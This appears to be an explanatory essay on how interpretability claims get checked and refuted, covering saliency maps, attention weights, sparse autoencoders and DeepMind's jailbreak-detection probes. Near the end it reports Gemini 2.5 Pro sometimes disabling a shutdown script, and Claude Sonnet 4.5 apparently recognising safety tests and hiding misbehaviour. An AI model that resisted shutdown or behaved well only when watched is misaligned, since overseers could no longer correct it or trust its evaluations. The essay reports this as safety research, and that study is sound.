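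Wu and colleagues also devised a strict test, which turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. For 45 of 100 networks, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it would take to try every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the coset explanation, or from the matrix explanation, which leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication. Wu and colleagues accept that a useless guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks themselves. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been working in the way the coset explanation requires, and got similar results, so the interventions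 were weaker evidence for that explanation than they had seemed.

The reconciliation could count as new research because it included a newly discovered structure and a new guarantee. It also explained a puzzle from the 2023 paper: why networks tend to learn one set of four-by-four matrices rather than another of the same size. The first set needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

Lan and colleagues describe this dispute at the start of their paper. Stander and colleagues copied the network and the task, so Lan and colleagues seem wrong to say the experiments were too different to compare. A better explanation is that each team found part of the mechanism and took it for the whole. Both had stated a true result too broadly, which was established by the third paper, 20 months after the first.

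The people involved were unusually open to criticism. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Neel Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Not all of the researchers depended on university rewards. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported the lead author of the 2023 paper and hosted part of the work by Wu and colleagues, two of whom had charitable grants for it. Stander worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The dispute is therefore better evidence about what conferences accept than about what universities encourage.

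### Checks that never become papers

Most checks get far less attention than this one. Lan and colleagues list several kinds that tend to disappear: replications, reruns under changed conditions, minor negative results, useful but unoriginal extra experiments, unfinished work, and objections to a single graph. In one of their examples, a researcher used another method to retest a well-known explanation of how the language model GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The retest recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and the result is in a comment under a blog post.

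Lan and colleagues also cite an online discussion of SAEs trained on random networks, the subject of Heap and colleagues' paper. One post, by the researcher Samuel Marks, begins, "In fact, this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" Some of those runs may be in longer papers, but if researchers keep repeating the experiment, the earlier results are probably hard to find.

Lan and colleagues think such "cleaning work" earns too little prestige for researchers with deadlines for new papers. They propose a public platform where anyone could post a partial result, a replication or a comment on one step of an experiment. Contributors would build a record to show employers, as programmers do with their code. Users would turn common lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on a random network. Software would track which claims depend on which, and warn people who follow a claim when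 one of its assumptions fails.

The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need active users. It would also need employers who value the record. A hiring committee that ignores replications in journals is unlikely to value a list of them on a website.

Six of the seven authors list the startup Martian among their affiliations. They argue that interpretability findings go unused in fields such as medicine because the people who would rely on them cannot certify that they are valid. An interpretability company could gain if audits reassured its customers, so the authors have a commercial interest in the system they propose. This is a reason to treat their claims about demand with care, but it has little bearing on their examples of buried checks, which anyone can look up.

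### What helps universities check

Students have the resources to run many checks, since open models are free to download and a network as small as the one in the group-composition dispute takes little compute to train. Even Kohrt's replication of the science simulation seems to have begun as a student project, since the name of its code archive is German for "bachelor's thesis".

Academics also have no product to defend. Potts (2025), who works at Stanford, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer and that he had no success story to point to. He was writing for a meeting that Anthropic and the startup Goodfire had organised. A company selling interpretability as a safety tool would have more to lose by saying the same. But Potts was criticising the field's record, not withdrawing a result of his own.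 An academic can also have a flagship method, one that other researchers publicly associate with that person or team, and may be as reluctant as a company to see it fail.

Conferences are also changing their rules. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, lets authors submit a paper as "Negative Results" and tells reviewers that originality need not mean an entirely new method. Its guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets require reviewers who complain of a lack of novelty to cite the earlier work, because vague complaints are unfair to authors. These rules make it harder for reviewers to dismiss a check out of hand, though they can still give it a low score.

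Some journals go further and review a study's plan, accept the study before anyone knows the result, and publish the paper if the researchers follow the plan. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites evidence that such papers report negative results much more often than the general literature does. Accepting studies in advance removes the penalty for a dull result, but it suits a planned experiment better than the open-ended search through neurons that produced the coset explanation.

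A surprising negative result can also count as new. Heap and colleagues reported a result that few users of SAEs would have expected, and the papers refuting saliency maps and attention as explanations became well known. Novelty bias therefore does the most harm to checks with expected results, which readers may never hear about.

The same bias gives people who check a claim a reason to present a partial correction as a rival theory. Stander and colleagues wrote that they and Chughtai's team had reached "completely different conclusions" about the network. Wu and colleagues later showed that the patterns the two teams had found in individual neurons were compatible. Stander's team may simply have believed what they wrote, which the evidence at the time allowed.

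## Does refuting well-known methods help or harm a career?

The group-composition dispute was about a tiny network that nobody relied on. Refuting a popular method brings more attention, but it can also annoy more people, including some who review papers and write references. Three well-known exchanges, over saliency maps, attention and SAEs, give some idea of how critics fare.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

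By 2018 researchers had invented many ways of drawing saliency maps, and they often chose between them by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working back from the output to the input. After each step they drew the map again and compared it with the original. A network with random weights contains no information about birds, so a map that explains why the trained network answered "bird" should look very different by the end.

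They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label 7. Such a network can memorise its training examples but does no better than guessing on new pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, reports that many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a zero, and it counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing both checks.

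The best-known failure was guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces unusually crisp pictures. Its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, even though those layers turn edges and textures into an answer. Another method multiplies the gradient by the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the outline of the bird in the image stayed visible throughout. This is less surprising, because multiplying almost anything by a picture of a bird preserves the bird's shape. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without any training or model to explain.

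Adebayo and colleagues then had to correct their own critique. In an early version, they wrote that randomising the network had no effect at all on guided backpropagation. In an erratum on their code page, they conceded that randomising the lower layers does distort the map. They added that even the map from a fully random network looks very like the input image, and that the paper's findings were unchanged.

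*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raised a more serious objection, arguing that the result depends on the images. In a photograph of one bird against a plain sky, the bird contains nearly all the edges, so a map of a random network will probably highlight the bird. A correct map of the trained network should highlight the bird too, so the two maps may look alike even if there is nothing wrong with the method.

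Yona and Greenfeld made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map for either network has to pick out one object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both did this, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. On this evidence, the checks give no reason to prefer one method to the other. The 2018 observation about ordinary photographs still holds, but it is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first seemed. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the correct map is generally unknown, so passing their version of the checks doesn't prove a method right either.

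The test still became standard. Within a year, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had altered two existing methods so that the bird's outline largely disappeared when the weights were random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new kind of image model and runs the randomisation test on its maps as a routine check. The test gives people who build new methods a reason to cite the critics, which they would not have if the critics had only reported that some old methods were bad.

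Adebayo was a doctoral student at MIT at the time, and later moved to Guide Labs, a startup that launched an interpretability platform called Clarity in June 2026. Criticising interpretability methods evidently did not keep him from working in the field. It may even have helped him, because a company that sells interpretability tools can benefit from having someone known for exposing bad ones. But nobody can tell how his career would have gone without the paper.

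### Attention and its defenders

Many language models contain an attention component, which gives each word of the input a weight. The model bases its answer on a weighted average of its internal activity for the words. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and presented it as the reason for the answer. For example, if a model classifies a film review as positive and gives most weight to "brilliant", a researcher might cite that word as the reason.

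In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations and should not be treated as if they did. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the answer when the word was left out. These measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights in trained models and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the answer almost unchanged, which they found easily.

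A simplified example shows why alternative weights are easy to find. Suppose a model gives "brilliant" and "moving" a score of 2 each and "and" a score of −1, and attention gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7.

If we swap the first two weights, the average is still 1.7, but the heatmap now highlights "moving". A typical film review in one of the datasets has 179 words and the answer is a single number, so a huge number of different weightings give the same result.

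Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with other measures but disputed their search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text without showing that any working model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention weights can be one explanation without being the only possible one.

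They had made some of these points in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace responded quickly. Jain and Wallace had posted their paper on 26 February 2019, and by 8 May they had posted a revised version that dealt with some of the objections but kept the title.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the revised paper's claims in four ways on a subset of the same datasets. They first forced the model to give every word equal weight. Scores on news articles hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 out of 1 on one dataset, so the model hardly needed attention there and was a poor test of whether attention explains anything. The score for recognising diabetes from hospital notes fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

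They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied from the starting point alone. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

In the other two tests, they trained a complete model to give similar answers with very different attention weights, then tested those weights in a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. The training worked, but the alternative weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

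On hospital notes about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). Here Wiegreffe and Pinter's own test gives no reason to prefer the originals, which is closer to what Jain and Wallace would have expected. Wiegreffe and Pinter are accordingly modest in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), where they warn against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to test attention on their own task.

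The critique led researchers to improve attention as well as argue about it. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls the critique influential despite concerns about its approach, and lists several changes to attention that it inspired. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a later test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words until the model's answer changed. In that test, multiplying attention by its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone.

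People still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention weights to show which sentences of a legal case led a model to predict that a particular law applies. It cites both sides of the debate over whether attention is an explanation, and adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one. It also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes, which many earlier users of attention did not do.

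Both pairs of researchers published at major language-processing conferences in 2019. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave invited talks about their reply to Jain and Wallace, whom they thanked in their conference talk. There is no sign that the disagreement hurt either pair's publication record.

### SAEs on random language models

The third exchange is about a finding by Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol that automatic descriptions of SAE features often score about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

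The paper offers an explanation. Any sentence touches on only a few of all possible topics. Suppose the list z records how strongly each topic is present, with nearly every entry zero, and the columns of D give each topic a direction. The input is then x = Dz. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The list z is the same as before and only the directions have changed, so an SAE might recover the topics even if the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may add this kind of structure as well as preserve it. They left open which effect matters more in language models.

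SAE researchers had a fairly good answer. Bricken and colleagues had tried a random network in 2023 and found many features that responded to a single word, plus others they could not interpret. They concluded that training adds structure beyond what is in the text. One SAE researcher made a similar point online about the new paper, saying that a description such as "responds to the word *file*" can very easily score well, so high scores for a random network are not very surprising. The researcher still called the paper a valid contribution because it covered many more layers and included more controls.

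Heap and colleagues had themselves reported the difference in single-word features. The disagreement was mostly about how much the similar scores counted against SAEs, and they changed their emphasis on this point. In January 2025 their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and its introduction suggested that SAEs give "limited insights into the computational structure" that a model has learned. By January 2026 the title was *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In that version they claim the similarity only in "many settings" and conclude that a high average score is not enough on its own. They also state that the result does not imply that SAEs fail on real models, and they add a section on limitations.

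They narrowed their claim from the worth of SAEs to the worth of the scores, but the main result didn't change. Even the first version had suggested, further down, that the scores might not capture how abstract a feature is. The biggest changes were to the title and abstract, which are all that many people read.

The narrower claim has also held up better. Korznikov and colleagues later kept the trained language model and instead fixed part of the SAE at random values, either the feature directions or the pattern of activity. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If an SAE can do this well without learning its features properly, a high score is weak evidence that it has learned them.

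Both papers reached leading conferences, Heap and colleagues' at ICLR 2026 and Korznikov and colleagues' at ICML 2026. Heap's Bristol team had little reason to be hostile to SAEs, since his three co-authors, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison, had released their own SAE method in 2024. Heap came from another area. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning research, lists two earlier papers under his name, both about statistical inference. A lead author in that position probably depends less on the goodwill of SAE researchers. It is too soon to tell how the Bristol paper has affected anyone's career.

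### Who gets noticed

The two older critiques have been cited often. Adebayo and colleagues' paper had 2,324 citations by May 2026, and Paper Digest, which ranks papers by influence, placed it tenth among papers from the 2018 NeurIPS conference in its March 2026 edition. Jain and Wallace's paper has more than 1,600 citations.

Comparing these totals with citation counts for the methods would be misleading. Guided backpropagation comes from a 2014 paper about the design of image networks, and attention from a 2014 paper about translation. The translation paper has far more citations than the papers criticizing attention, but most people who cite it aren't trying to explain a model's behavior. Citing a refutation doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it either, as the legal paper shows.

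A bigger problem is that we know about these critics because they succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students each spend some months testing a popular method. Eighty find that it works and have nothing surprising to publish, 15 publish a refutation that hardly anyone reads, and five publish one that makes them well known. Anyone who looked only at those five would conclude that refutation is a good career move, even though testing the method didn't help the careers of the other 95.

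Some refutations of SAEs seem to have interested few readers. In June 2026 Potts posted *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap song about interpretability, with long explanatory notes. There Potts recalls that most negative evaluations of SAEs "carried little weight" until influential insiders in the SAE movement began to criticise SAEs too. Potts also complains that Anthropic's ideas get attention automatically, while other researchers usually have to do well on a benchmark first.

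Potts has a stake in this question. He helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods at steering a model's output, and he works on a rival family of methods. He admits that one of his lines about Anthropic is "sour grapes". Still, his account fits the other cases reasonably well. A refutation seems to reach more people if its authors are already known, or if it gives others a test they can use.

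Senior support may matter even more to junior critics, who may later need a reference, a review or a job from the people they criticise. Adebayo's co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, who was already famous for inventing a method of generating images. Potts wrote half of the song because he felt "duty-bound", as an adviser, to defend two of the benchmark paper's authors after somebody recorded a rap attacking it. In the group-composition dispute, Stander's team had encouragement from Nanda, one of the people they were criticising. A student who criticises a method their supervisor built may get no such help.

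Retaliation would also be very hard to see. A lukewarm reference leaves no public record, and neither does a student who drops a refutation after a supervisor advises against it. The friendly exchanges described above show that critics can get on well with the people they criticise, but not how many critics kept quiet, and the students with most to fear are the least likely to have published any criticism.

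### The temptation to overstate

All three teams of critics later weakened their initial claims. Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the statement that guided backpropagation did not respond to randomisation at all. Jain and Wallace revised their paper in about ten weeks, and Heap and colleagues changed their title within a year.

Critics have an incentive to make the first version of a claim strong. A surprising result is easier to publish, and "attention is not explanation" is easier to remember than "attention weights often disagree with gradients on these datasets". If the claim proves too broad, they can post a revised preprint and lose little, because the core of the result usually survives. In the earlier model, a is small for a critic who only has to give up the broadest part of the claim. This may be why these critics corrected themselves faster than many researchers who wrote the psychology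 papers described earlier.

None of this explains why these authors wrote what they did. Researchers in a new area often misjudge how far a result extends, and they are supposed to revise their papers after criticism. Critics can also understate their objections. A student who fears the reaction may bury a serious objection in an appendix, and such cases are hard to count.

Overstated refutations also do harm, because they can turn people away from a method that is merely limited. Potts worries about doing this and prefers to judge the field claim by claim. In the notes to the song, he compares the sudden loss of interest in SAEs to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves. Much of that loss of interest had causes other than the Bristol paper, including tests on practical tasks.

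Researchers may also keep citing the stronger version of a refutation. In February 2026, a month after Heap and colleagues narrowed their title, Korznikov and colleagues cited the paper under the old one.

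## Why did Google DeepMind publish results against sparse autoencoders while other labs kept using them?

In March 2025, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and said it would make research on them a lower priority. The team had spent a year building SAEs, and its tests were among those that did most to reduce interest in the method. Anthropic's researchers knew of much the same evidence and kept developing SAEs.

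### What the labs had put into SAEs

SAEs became popular in 2023 through two papers, one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and one by Hoagy Cunningham and others at MATS. By May 2024 Anthropic had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. FeedBagel's summary of that work, *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), mentions features for abstract as well as concrete ideas, including some related to deception and power-seeking. Anthropic also let the public try "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had greatly amplified the feature for it.

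Part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was a plan called enumerative safety. If researchers could list every concept in a model and read each one accurately, they could check that none amounted to an intention to deceive. Marks, who works at Anthropic, later wrote that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards this plan.

Stephen Casper of MIT had doubts from the start. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper with ten predictions posted earlier that month. Casper admired the experiments but had expected more, and worried that Anthropic might be doing interpretability research more for "safety washing" than for practical safety work.

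Google DeepMind had itself committed heavily to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In its first informal update, in 2024, the team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said the project had used about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computing power as training GPT-3.

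### Detecting harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran DeepMind's 2025 study, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs ought to have an edge. They chose to detect from a chatbot's internal activity whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's refusals.

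The team took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. A detector that had only learned the wording of one jailbreak should do badly on this set.

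The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in one layer of the model. The SAE-based probe computed a weighted sum of only k features,

score = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ,

with k between 1 and 50. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar prompts, since it had more numbers to work with. But it expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts has less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

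The measure was the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features fit the training data but, contrary to the prediction, did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

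The team then tried to improve the original SAEs by training them further on conversations written by the chatbot, which their training data had lacked. This closed only about half of the gap. In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the original SAE seems to have lost information that the probe needed.

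SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. After the team removed such differences, the linear probe could no longer learn them either. Smith and colleagues point out that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, but they suspect that simpler methods would have found the same flaws.

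The team was also unsure what the failure meant. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, so the SAE could be working properly while the linear probe combined many concepts into a useful mixture. Or the concept might be there and the SAE had failed to learn it. The team was no longer confident that even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the probe. It still concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

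### Other tests and two flattering scores

The DeepMind team would not have changed direction because of one experiment alone, and Smith and colleagues cite several others. The most similar is Kantamneni and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested SAE probes on many datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. On average, ordinary linear probes did better in every condition. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no reliable way to improve a set of standard methods by adding SAE probes to it.

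*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly gave promising results, but the advantage disappeared each time the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Anyone who stopped at the promising stage would have published a favourable result in good faith. An earlier post about the same project had been noticeably more positive.

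SAEs had also done poorly on AxBench, the steering benchmark that Potts helped create. Other groups had poor results when they used SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to detect deception. Anthropic's researchers, however, found that SAE probes had a small advantage on prompts about misusing biology. The advantage came from taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried this too and found little benefit, perhaps because the evidence of harmful intent gathers at the end of a prompt.

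These results are not fully independent. *Takeaways* appears on Nanda's list of posts, so he contributed to two of the main negative evaluations. AxBench came from a separate group, but that group works on rival methods.

SAEs had looked better than this for so long partly because of how researchers scored them. The usual test is to replace a model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The "loss" measures how bad the predictions are, and many papers reported

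loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with activity set to zero − normal loss).

Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE, and 13 with the activity set to zero. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The score is this high because setting the activity to zero practically destroys the model, so almost anything scores well by comparison. Any weaker model with a loss of 3 would also score 91%.

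Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, argued that this scale misleads people outside the field, because a rise in loss from 2 to 3 can undo most of a model's training. Bushnaq preferred to measure how much of the original training compute it would take to train a model as good as the one running on the SAE's reconstruction. The best result then known was OpenAI's figure of 10% for GPT-4, and Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or lower. Even a good reconstruction wouldn't prove much, because the network's own neurons reconstruct its activity perfectly and are still hard to interpret.

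Smith and colleagues noticed a similar problem with interpretability scores. The standard score is an average over all features, so it gives a feature that fires once in a million words the same weight as one that fires constantly. In principle, an SAE could score well with a huge number of features that each respond to a single pair of words, even if a few meaningless features account for all of its useful output. The team recommended giving more weight to features that fire often.

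### The argument with Anthropic

The most useful reply came from Marks, who thought the experiment was valuable but that DeepMind had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Even if an SAE broke all of the model's activity perfectly into concepts that people could understand, a probe using a few of those concepts might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. Marks therefore argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. If they don't, other interpretability methods would have failed the same test.

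Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't an interpretability method, because nobody looks at what it has learned. On this view, when such a probe beats an SAE, it shows that interpretability was less necessary for the task than people thought, which would mean DeepMind had conceded too little. Arthur Conmy, one of the study's authors, partly accepted this and said the evidence had lowered his expectations of interpretability in general, but he still thought SAEs had done badly for the amount invested in them.

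Nanda replied that people care about harmful intent, and that if linear probes detect it and SAEs don't, this counts against SAEs. He would not have worried if SAEs had lost narrowly, but the wide gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason. He added that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and technical flaws in SAEs, and that it was awkward to present this overall judgement with only one of the experiments behind it.

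One of those flaws is feature absorption, which Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours with an example. A model may represent both "starts with E" and "elephant". Training pushes an SAE to use as few features as possible, and the word "elephant" always starts with E, so the SAE can use one fewer feature by leaving "starts with E" inactive on that word. The first feature then means "starts with E, except for elephant and several other words". A user who sees it inactive may wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing the first letter. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has reduced this problem.

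Tom McGrath of the startup Goodfire defended SAEs on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn something truly new only through methods that find patterns without labelled examples. Nanda largely agreed that SAEs were good at this kind of discovery. He leaned towards thinking it should be the field's central focus, though he wasn't sure.

Marks also conceded some points. He had led work that used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. The method was appealing because it didn't need examples labelled by gender. Somebody then found that deleting gendered words worked well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected, which made him less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He also agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's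 concepts should change their minds substantially. He had never expected that much himself, and had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to sort a model's activity into groups.

### What the labs did next

Anthropic continued to use SAEs and built related tools. In March 2025 it published a method for tracing how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. The method relies on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of only reconstructing its activity. Anthropic's researchers also gave several teams a model with a hidden goal, and a team with an SAE found the goal first. Nanda has called this one of his favourite results in interpretability, although Marks, who co-wrote the study, notes that searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to using an SAE.

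In June 2026 Anthropic published a new SAE variant and described SAEs as a valuable tool. A month earlier it had reported on how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour. But it was also working on a possible successor. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs taught the company a great deal and that their outputs are complex and don't explain themselves. Kantamneni, whose earlier paper had questioned whether SAEs were useful, was by then at Anthropic and a lead author of the new paper, and Marks was a co-author.

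OpenAI published an unfavorable figure about SAEs before most of the outside criticism appeared. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which proposes adjusting the language model to suit the SAE, traces the 10% figure for GPT-4 to OpenAI's 2024 paper. OpenAI later worked on circuit sparsity, which involves training networks with mostly zero connections to find simpler circuits. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks and argues that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated". This is a personal opinion, but it suggests that researchers can move on from SAEs and still pursue the full understanding that made SAEs attractive.

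Google DeepMind's team moved furthest from that ambition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025, the team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models and that should indicate progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. If they want to explore without a task, they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they found.

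In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being warned that it would be shut down before it finished solving a set of maths problems. The team expected to need sophisticated tools, but began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the network's internals.

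The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in some safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activity on one prompt about being tested and another about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activity as it ran. Misbehaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025) emphasised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a single pair of prompts had been enough and that SAEs did no better. So Anthropic used simple methods when they worked, even though it had invested more in SAEs than almost anyone else.

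DeepMind also kept making SAEs, so the labs' actions were more alike than their announcements. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind acknowledged that the team had given basic research on such tools a lower priority. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that a surge of work using SAEs to study how models behave prompted the release. Google DeepMind (2025) advertised the collection as a microscope for language models.

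### Explaining the difference

DeepMind could publish its results with little work and little risk to its reputation. Smith and colleagues presented them as a series of research notes that did not suit a paper, and the team's 2024 update had asked readers not to treat such notes as work on which it would "stake our reputation". Informal notes also let researchers publish small checks. For example, the team reported in the 2024 update that Anthropic's ghost grads did worse than the older method until it modified them.

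But DeepMind copied Anthropic's practice of publishing informal notes, which Anthropic continues. The practice may explain why both labs publish more negative results than a journal would attract, but not why they made different decisions about SAEs. Pay doesn't explain the difference either, since researchers at all three companies earn salaries and presumably depend less on publications than a doctoral student does. Negative results could also be published as formal papers, as when ICML accepted one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

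The DeepMind team also had other work to turn to. In February 2025, a month before it published its results, it was advertising for researchers in applied interpretability. Its announcement listed comparisons between versions of a model, studies of deliberately deceptive models, and research on models that reason at length. Team members could drop the method while keeping their jobs and using most of their skills, which must have made the decision easier. Anthropic had alternatives too, but its newest method for tracing computations depended on close relatives of SAEs. Giving up on SAEs and their relatives would have undermined work it was just publishing.

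How closely each lab was publicly identified with SAEs may also have mattered. Anthropic had produced the best-known SAE papers and Golden Gate Claude, so it would have been conceding more about a flagship method. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described understanding what models are thinking as a task of overriding importance, though that commits the company to interpretability in general and not to SAEs. DeepMind had designed new kinds of SAE and given away hundreds of them, but it had less to concede because it had joined a research programme that others made famous.

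Anthropic did not behave much like a company protecting SAEs from criticism, which weakens this explanation. Three of its researchers co-wrote the January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, alongside Nanda and Conmy, and Smith and colleagues refer readers to that survey for a list of the method's problems. Anthropic later employed Kantamneni. It made its plainest public remark about the limits of SAEs while announcing a replacement, when it is easier to admit that the old tool is awkward, but its staff had discussed the flaws long before.

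Sincere disagreement explains the split at least as much as incentives do. In *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. Nanda had come to a similar view by the end of 2025. If most of the evidence fits this pattern, whether a lab should keep using SAEs depends on what it wants to do. A team exploring the behaviour of new models has good reason to keep them, while one that wants monitors for harmful prompts that need little compute should use linear probes.

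Google DeepMind's account of Lindsey's team supports the view that the two groups had ordinary reasons to choose different methods, and that neither has to be hiding an error. Lindsey prefers to follow his curiosity and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind thinks this works unusually well for his team because the team has good judgement and is among the first to examine new models, so almost any exploration may turn up something interesting.

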